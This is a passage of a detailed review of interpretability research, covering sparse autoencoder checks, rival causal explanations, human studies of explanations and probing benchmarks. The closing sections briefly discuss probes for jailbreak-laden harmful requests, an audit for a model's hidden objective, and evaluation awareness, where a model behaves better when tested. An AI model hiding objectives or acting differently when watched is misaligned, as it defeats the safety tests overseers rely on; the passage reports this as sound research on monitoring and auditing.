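Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the models, which was how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

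H = −Σ_t p(t)·log p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models H rose from layer to layer, while in random models it tended to stay lower. The trained models' features therefore became less tied to single tokens in later layers, a change the label scores did not reflect.

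Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why random networks have sparse features. One is that the input already consists of a few active features at a time, and the random layers preserve this structure. If an activation vector is x = D·z, where z is a list of mostly inactive features and D holds their directions, then multiplying by random weights W gives W·x = (W·D)·z, which changes the directions but leaves the same few features active.

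The other hypothesis is that random layers create or strengthen such structure. In a small experiment, inputs made of sparse features were much easier to describe sparsely than featureless random noise, but most of this difference disappeared after both passed through a random network. This supports the hypothesis, at least in that small network. The paper leaves open which effect matters more in language models.

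At least one method finds few or no features in random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw dimensions without training an SAE. In random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 features scored high enough to count as discoverable, while in a random version of Mistral 7B, 11 did. These results are encouraging, but they come from only one random version of each model.

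### Autoencoders with random parts

Another approach keeps the trained language model and puts the randomness in the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three restricted kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. The first kept its decoder fixed at random directions. The second kept its encoder fixed, so random weights determined which inputs each feature responded to. The third could adjust its feature directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

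The third kind scored close to ordinary SAEs. It explained 79% of the variance in activations and its labels scored 0.88, compared with 85% and 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. It also did about as well on a test of changing one fact in the model, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests don't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

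The conclusion is reasonable, but that SAE's features are much less random than they sound, because training can still change them a lot. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions here, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, ignoring the sign. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach about 0.6 with a direction that helps reduce the training loss.

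The SAEs with completely fixed parts are a better test, and they did clearly worse on most measures. They explained only 58% to 60% of the variance and scored about 0.57 to 0.63 on changing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. But with a fixed decoder, the single best feature for a concept still detected it with 70% accuracy, the same as in an ordinary SAE. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck, so finding one good feature is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

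Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features, while TopK SAEs recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common features. All four types explained about 71% of the variance in this second test, so explained variance did not reveal the difference. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

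Some of the tests are also unreliable themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the tests in SAEBench five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Label scores had a standard deviation of only 0.004, but two SAEs scored once each would still have to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to count as real. Chanin also compared four similar types of SAE, trained three times each. On several measures, a different type came first in each of the three repetitions.

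One of the worst measures automates the professor-and-nurse experiment of Marks and colleagues. It measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when the features most associated with that bias are removed. At some settings, the score fell as SAE training continued. This doesn't undermine the original experiment, which measured the classifier's accuracy directly.

### Training the same autoencoder again

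An explanation made of SAE features also depends on which features the SAE happens to learn. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

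The two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features in Pythia 160M, and 30% of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs produced further matches only slowly, and about 35% of the features in a Pythia SAE still had no match in any of eight others. Features without a match had lower label scores on average, but some were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A feature with a clear label may therefore still be missing from a second SAE.

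Two SAEs can also describe the same activations without sharing any features. Suppose some activations are spread evenly around a circle. One SAE might place three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300. Both describe the plane equally well, but each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none counts as shared.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared at least 95% of the time, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing at most 5% of the time. On average, a feature reappeared about 75% of the time. This average isn't directly comparable with the 42% above, because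 the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ.

The unstable features seldom reappeared individually, but their directions lay in much the same region of activation space in every SAE. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 shared a plane. SAEs found the 80 unrelated features almost every time, but a feature in the plane had only about a one-in-four chance of reappearing. This shows that crowding features into a few dimensions is enough to make them unstable, though the instability in GPT-2 may also have other causes.

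The unstable features also mattered less. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. Their labels more often described word fragments, while the labels of stable features more often described phrases. This makes the result from Paulo and Belrose less worrying, since a feature that disappears when one retrains the SAE often contributes little. But someone explaining a particular decision may need one of these minor features.

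More training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off. Changing the type of SAE helped more. With about the same number of active features, an SAE with an ordinary sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

Stability across runs also distinguished a trained network from a random one, which label scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, although many of the remaining features still had labels that scored well. Retraining is therefore a useful check, but it can't catch errors that every run repeats. In absorption, for example, a feature such as "starts with S" stays inactive on some words that start with S. This lowers the sparsity penalty in any run, so the same gap could well appear each time.

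Some uses of an SAE don't depend on its individual features. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses measurements from a whole SAE to detect text that is unlike a model's training data, and its results were nearly identical with three different random starts. An explanation that names individual features can't rely on this consistency. The transcoders used to build attribution graphs may have the same problem, but these studies tested SAEs.

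### Comparing circuits with chance

Minor experimental choices also change which circuit a search finds, according to *The Dead Salmons*, which cites a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues. The earlier work on faithfulness scores had shown that the same circuit can pass or fail depending on the ablation.

One response is to treat a circuit as a hypothesis and test it statistically, as a 2024 paper by Shi and colleagues proposed. For example, the 87% score of the 26-head circuit for choosing between two names would mean little if many random sets of 26 heads scored as high. If none of 99 random sets did, the probability of getting such a result by luck would be 1/100. Even if a circuit passes this test, another carefully chosen circuit might do just as well.

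### Two algorithms that fit one network

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard than matching outputs. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. To test this, researchers need a map from each variable to the activations that represent it.

They then use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that tests a prediction about the output. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copy the activations for one variable from the source run into the base run. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree. The test of whether a language model carries a 1 in addition used this method.

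Take network A, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2. The any-and-both algorithm computes XOR as

P = x1 OR x2

Q = x1 AND x2

output = P AND NOT Q

Let P be true when h1 is above 0.5, let Q be true when h2 is above 0.5, and let the output be 1 when y is above 0.5. With (1,1) as the base and (1,0) as the source, swapping Q changes it from true to false. P stays true, so the algorithm predicts an output of 1. In the network, h1 stays at 2 and h2 falls to 0, so y is 2, which counts as 1. There are 32 swaps, one for each of the two variables in each of the 16 pairs of inputs, and the network agrees with the algorithm on all of them.

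The only-one algorithm, which describes network B, is a rival:

U = x1 AND NOT x2

V = x2 AND NOT x1

output = U OR V

It can't fit the original network A, because (1,0) and (0,1) produce the same hidden activations. But if we again add the unit h3 = ReLU(x1) with an output weight of 0, we can find U and V along directions that mix the units.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | U = h3 − h2 | V = h1 − h2 − h3 | y |
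|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To swap U from (1,0) into (0,0) while keeping V and h2 at 0, we have to set both h1 and h3 to 1. The network then outputs 1, as the only-one algorithm predicts. Because y always equals U + V, all 32 swaps agree here too.

Both algorithms therefore score perfectly on the same network. Yet the network still computes y without using h3. The swap takes information from h3 about which input is on and writes it into h1, which does affect y. Makelov and colleagues found similar illusions when they searched for directions to patch.

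This example needed only weighted sums of activations. A more flexible map, such as another neural network, could compute almost any variable from the activations as long as different inputs produce different activations, which they usually do in a large random network. After a swap, the map could set the activations to whatever values make the network give the predicted output. The map, rather than the network, would then carry out the algorithm. *The Dead Salmons* cites Sutter and colleagues (2025) for the finding that causal abstraction methods can produce explanations for random networks.

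### Counting every explanation of a small network

The extra unit h3 was artificial, so trained networks might have fewer rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this by training networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly.

They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR without the rest of the network, and found 85. They then tried to interpret every unit in each circuit as a logic gate, requiring each gate to follow from the gates before it. A circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average.

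This happens partly because a unit can often represent more than one gate. In network A, h1 represents OR if we draw the line between off and on at 0.5, but AND if we draw it at 1.5. Only the first reading works, because no other unit in network A could represent OR. In a larger network, either reading can work because other units can provide the missing gate.

Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that matched their variables in every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. These matches used whole units, unlike the rival in the example above, which used mixed directions. Restricting the map to whole units therefore doesn't guarantee a single explanation.

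Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and units from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates.

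These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they give the same algorithm and only place it in different units. If a network computes something twice, as GPT-2 small seems to do with its backup heads, both explanations can be correct but incomplete. This can't account for all of the disagreement, because two different algorithms also passed the test in the same network.

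It is also uncertain how far the result applies to large models. The researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched its last few layers, which had three units each. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers alone. The search was possible only because the layers were so narrow, and nobody can count a language model's explanations this way. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why.

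### Choosing among explanations that pass

Researchers could restrict which explanations they allow. For example, allowing only explanations that use whole units rules out the only-one algorithm for network A with h3. But if real networks store features along mixed directions, this rule would also exclude correct explanations. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always leave only one. In the earlier example y = min(1, u1 + u2), where either unit is enough to produce the output, a circuit with only u1 and a circuit with only u2 are equally small and equally accurate. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, choosing the sparsest circuits still left several candidates.

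Another reply is to require an explanation to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions partly as being able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. On (2,0), both algorithms predict an output of 1 because only one input is on, but the network outputs 0. Both algorithms are therefore incomplete, and this result gives no reason to prefer either.

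A new intervention can distinguish the two algorithms. If we set h3 to 1 on the input (0,0), U becomes 1, so the only-one algorithm predicts that the network's output will change to 1. The any-and-both algorithm correctly predicts that the output will stay at 0.

*The Dead Salmons* generalises this approach. A researcher should state which questions an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to score a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

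L(e) = E[D(network's answer, e's answer)]

where D measures the difference between the two answers and E is the average over the questions. Interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e) when the questions are swaps and D is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Adding questions can eliminate rivals that had no errors before, while dropping questions never can. If several explanations survive, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

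Some researchers don't think a single explanation is necessary. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. They also note that Wu and colleagues, replying to the work on patching illusions, defended their explanations by arguing that these still predict and control the model's behaviour. By that standard, the only-one algorithm is useful, because setting U changes the output of network A as predicted.

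Whether that is enough depends on the purpose. Suppose x1 and x2 stood for two disqualifying facts about a loan applicant, and a regulator wanted to know whether the network treats them differently. The regulator might conclude from the only-one algorithm that the network checks which fact is present before deciding. Network A instead uses the any-and-both algorithm, which checks only whether either or both are present.

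## Usefulness to people and in practical tasks

An inaccurate explanation of a network's mechanism can still help someone predict, correct or monitor the network, and a perfectly accurate one can be too long to help anyone. Researchers therefore also test explanations by showing them to people or applying them to tasks such as detecting harmful requests, then comparing the results with what people or simpler methods achieve without them. Explanations have helped researchers find flaws in datasets, but in most direct comparisons simpler methods did as well or better.

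### Predicting a network's output

In a simulation study, people see some inputs with the network's outputs and explanations of those outputs, then predict its outputs on new inputs. If the explanations have taught them a rule that the network follows, they should do better than people who saw the same examples without explanations. Predictions are scored against the network's output even when it is wrong, so if the network calls a wolf a husky, the correct prediction is "husky".

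Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online to test six kinds of saliency map. Each person saw one kind of map or none, and went through three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. A control group saw maps that highlight eye-catching parts of a picture regardless of the classifier. The researchers hid the maps during the tests because a map can give away the classifier's answer. For example, if a map was red for "wolf" and blue for "husky", people could predict the answer perfectly without learning how the classifier works.

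Each of the three tasks had about 240 people, with about 30 per condition. In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. In the third, it told kit foxes from red foxes, and it had misclassified half of the pictures shown. The table gives people's accuracy averaged over the three rounds.

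| Maps shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control maps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Gradient saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

Colin and colleagues define a map's utility as accuracy with the map divided by accuracy without it, so Grad-CAM has a utility of 82.5/61.6 = 1.34 on the first task. Only SmoothGrad significantly improved accuracy on both of the first two tasks. None of the maps helped on the foxes.

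Low faithfulness doesn't seem to explain the failure. A common test of faithfulness deletes the pixels a map marks as most important and measures how far the classifier's score falls. Maps that did well on this test did not help people more, and may have helped slightly less. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape or colour matters. Maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This is only a correlation across three tasks, but it makes sense, since snow and grass are easy to tell apart once someone knows to look at the background.

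Explanations that name features are meant to supply what the maps leave out, but names alone may not be enough to help people. Colin and colleagues cite a study on synthetic data in which people had to identify the properties that biased a classifier. Concept-based explanations did not help them, and neither did counterfactual ones, which show how to change an input to get a different output.

### Distinguishing correct predictions from wrong ones

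*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes, in 19 studies with 50 people each. It covered two kinds of heatmap, Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two bird classifiers, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, whose explanations include both features and relations. ProtoPNet compares parts of a picture with ten stored image patches, called prototypes, for each of 200 species, and adds up the weighted similarities. ProtoTree uses prototypes as the tests in a decision tree. Both networks actually decide this way, so their explanations don't have the main weakness of a surrogate.

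In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four candidate species and tried to choose the correct one, with a 25% chance of guessing right. The researchers hid the species' names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

| Method | Correct predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct | Correct choice among four, when the classifier was right |
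|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People accepted most of the wrong predictions too. When the classifier was wrong, they chose the correct species from the four only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Even so, they said they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, so people's preference for explanations is poor evidence that the explanations help them. The margins they required were larger for riskier uses.

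ProtoTree's low scores seem to come from its features. People answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so confusion about trees doesn't explain the scores. But their ratings of how similar two patches looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's own similarity scores. Even an explanation that states the true features and the true relation between them can be of little use to someone who can't recognise the features.

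The way the researchers presented the explanations may have lowered these scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the activation values and sorts the prototypes by class, which many such networks don't do. It adds that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. For ProtoTree, Kim and colleagues showed participants the network's earlier decisions and had them make only the last two, because people in pilot studies found the full tree overwhelming. The participants were not bird experts. No group worked without explanations, so the scores can only be compared with guessing.

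### The source tag in the horse pictures

The best-known case of an explanation exposing a classifier's mistake comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. The researchers compared two image classifiers, a deep network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both classifiers recognised horses very accurately.

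They made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the output score and divides each unit's relevance R_j among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to it, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. Repeating this step layer by layer back to the pixels gives the heatmap.

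On some horse pictures, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The heatmap suggested that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, and the researchers tested this by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the deep network. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

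The researchers had found the tag in individual heatmaps before they grouped any. But looking through thousands takes too long, so they developed a method that shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, clusters similar ones and shows a person the groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse pictures fell into four groups: a horse and rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and hurdles or other surroundings typical of riding.

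Grouping also revealed that the deep network was using artificial borders as a sign of an aeroplane, which inspecting its heatmaps by hand had not shown. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of other pictures. Aeroplane pictures usually have plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to recognise the border pattern that padding them produced. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

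The tag was an easy case for heatmaps because it is simple to recognise and always in a corner. The case also involved only one feature, so it shows the value of finding features but not of describing how they combine.

### Detecting known concepts with sparse features

Sparse features have names and don't depend on a fixed position in the input, so they might reveal more than a heatmap. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features improve probes. They used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a text mentions a living room. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two answers, and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes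 with five standard classifiers trained on the model's ordinary activations.

To imitate choosing a method before seeing the test results, the researchers picked the method that did best on separate validation examples for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of clean data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also did not improve the average score when there were few training examples, one answer was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight datasets where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

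For example, a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature doesn't respond to the French phrase at all. The label was correct for the English examples but too broad.

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary probes. They used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic method on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to use, SAE probes won on 8.7% of the datasets.

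In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to practical monitoring, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They added jailbreaks, instructions designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. They tested the probes on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also included harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to put a harmful passage in capital letters.

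An ordinary linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations to see whether the SAE had lost the relevant information. This lowered the AUC by less than 0.003 on familiar kinds of request, but by about 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones. The reconstruction therefore left out information the probe needed to generalise. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing this study, other negative results and the known faults of SAEs.

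Marks, who had worked on the experiment that removed gender features from a profession classifier, objected that these probing studies don't test whether an SAE has found the model's concepts. Even perfect features might not produce a better probe, because people decided which requests count as harmful and the model might classify them differently. A reader commenting separately on the DeepMind study suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read. That would be closer to a simulation study, and a mismatch between the model's concepts and people's would matter less.

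### Steering a model towards a concept

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting a concept and for steering a model to write about it. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. To steer with an SAE feature, they added a multiple of its direction to the model's activations. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

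| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
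| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The list of concepts came from existing labels of these same SAE features, which should have favoured the SAEs. Choosing features with examples instead of labels raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the labels were evidently poor. But a classifier that only counted words scored almost as well, so the detection task required little understanding of the text. Choosing features that detected concepts better didn't improve steering, and a feature that responds to a concept may do little to produce it.

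Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this result. When they used labelled data to select and label the features, SAEs came close to the reference LoRA score on AxBench. The features also affected the output in line with their new labels. This suggests that the original labels made the features look worse than they were. However, LoRA itself scored well below prompting in the original comparison. Using labelled data also gives up much of the convenience of SAEs, which learn their features without labels.

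Prompting's better results remove one practical reason for using the features, because anyone who can describe the concept they want can ask the model for it. These results don't show that the features are wrong, since prompting doesn't explain how a model works.

### Finding concepts that nobody was looking for

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) replies that these negative results concern tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept. Training a probe requires examples of the concept, while an SAE produces a list of features that may include ones nobody had thought of. The paper suggests using SAEs to look for unknown biases in a model's outputs or unknown factors that predict a patient's health.

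The negative studies themselves contain examples of such discoveries. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated harmful requests from harmless ones unusually well, and found that only the harmless requests in their data included questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probes as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation feature that distinguished text by ChatGPT from text by people with an AUC of 0.82. In their dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while people's texts more often ended in a space.

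Another feature responded to ungrammatical sentences. Many of its apparent mistakes on CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English, were errors in the dataset. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the disputed sentences, the single feature matched the majority vote better than an ordinary linear probe did.

Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that ordinary probes could have led to the same discoveries. A linear probe also picked out the mislabelled sentences. When they ran the probe for ChatGPT's writing on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation. SAEs still have an advantage here because public websites already label many of their features, and because an SAE can separate clues that a linear probe combines into one score. But the discoveries were all flaws in datasets, so they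 are weaker evidence that SAEs can reveal unknown problems in a model.

Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from a different use, in which people know about an unwanted influence on a model but have no data that separates it from the intended one. One example is the influence of gender on the biased profession classifier. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. He still thinks features could help where no such shortcut exists. Someone replying to him doubted that the problem would arise in practice, because people could put the same effort into creating the missing data instead.

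### Auditing by a model's developer

Simple methods have also done well against complex ones in audits of large models. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where auditors looked for a model's hidden objective. Nanda (2025) reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering of the model's activations worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can make safety tests misleading because a model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

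Steering helps in such an audit because it lets auditors weaken the model's recognition of the test and see whether its behaviour changes. Unlike the concepts in AxBench, this recognition is hard to control by prompting, since telling a model that it isn't being tested may itself look like part of a test. But the evidence comes from a developer's work on its own model, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment without access to Claude's activations. The experiment also concerns a single known concept, so a successful intervention would show that the concept affects behaviour, but not how the model combines it with others. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since given up on fully reverse-engineering models and now judges its methods by measurable tasks tied to specific safety goals.
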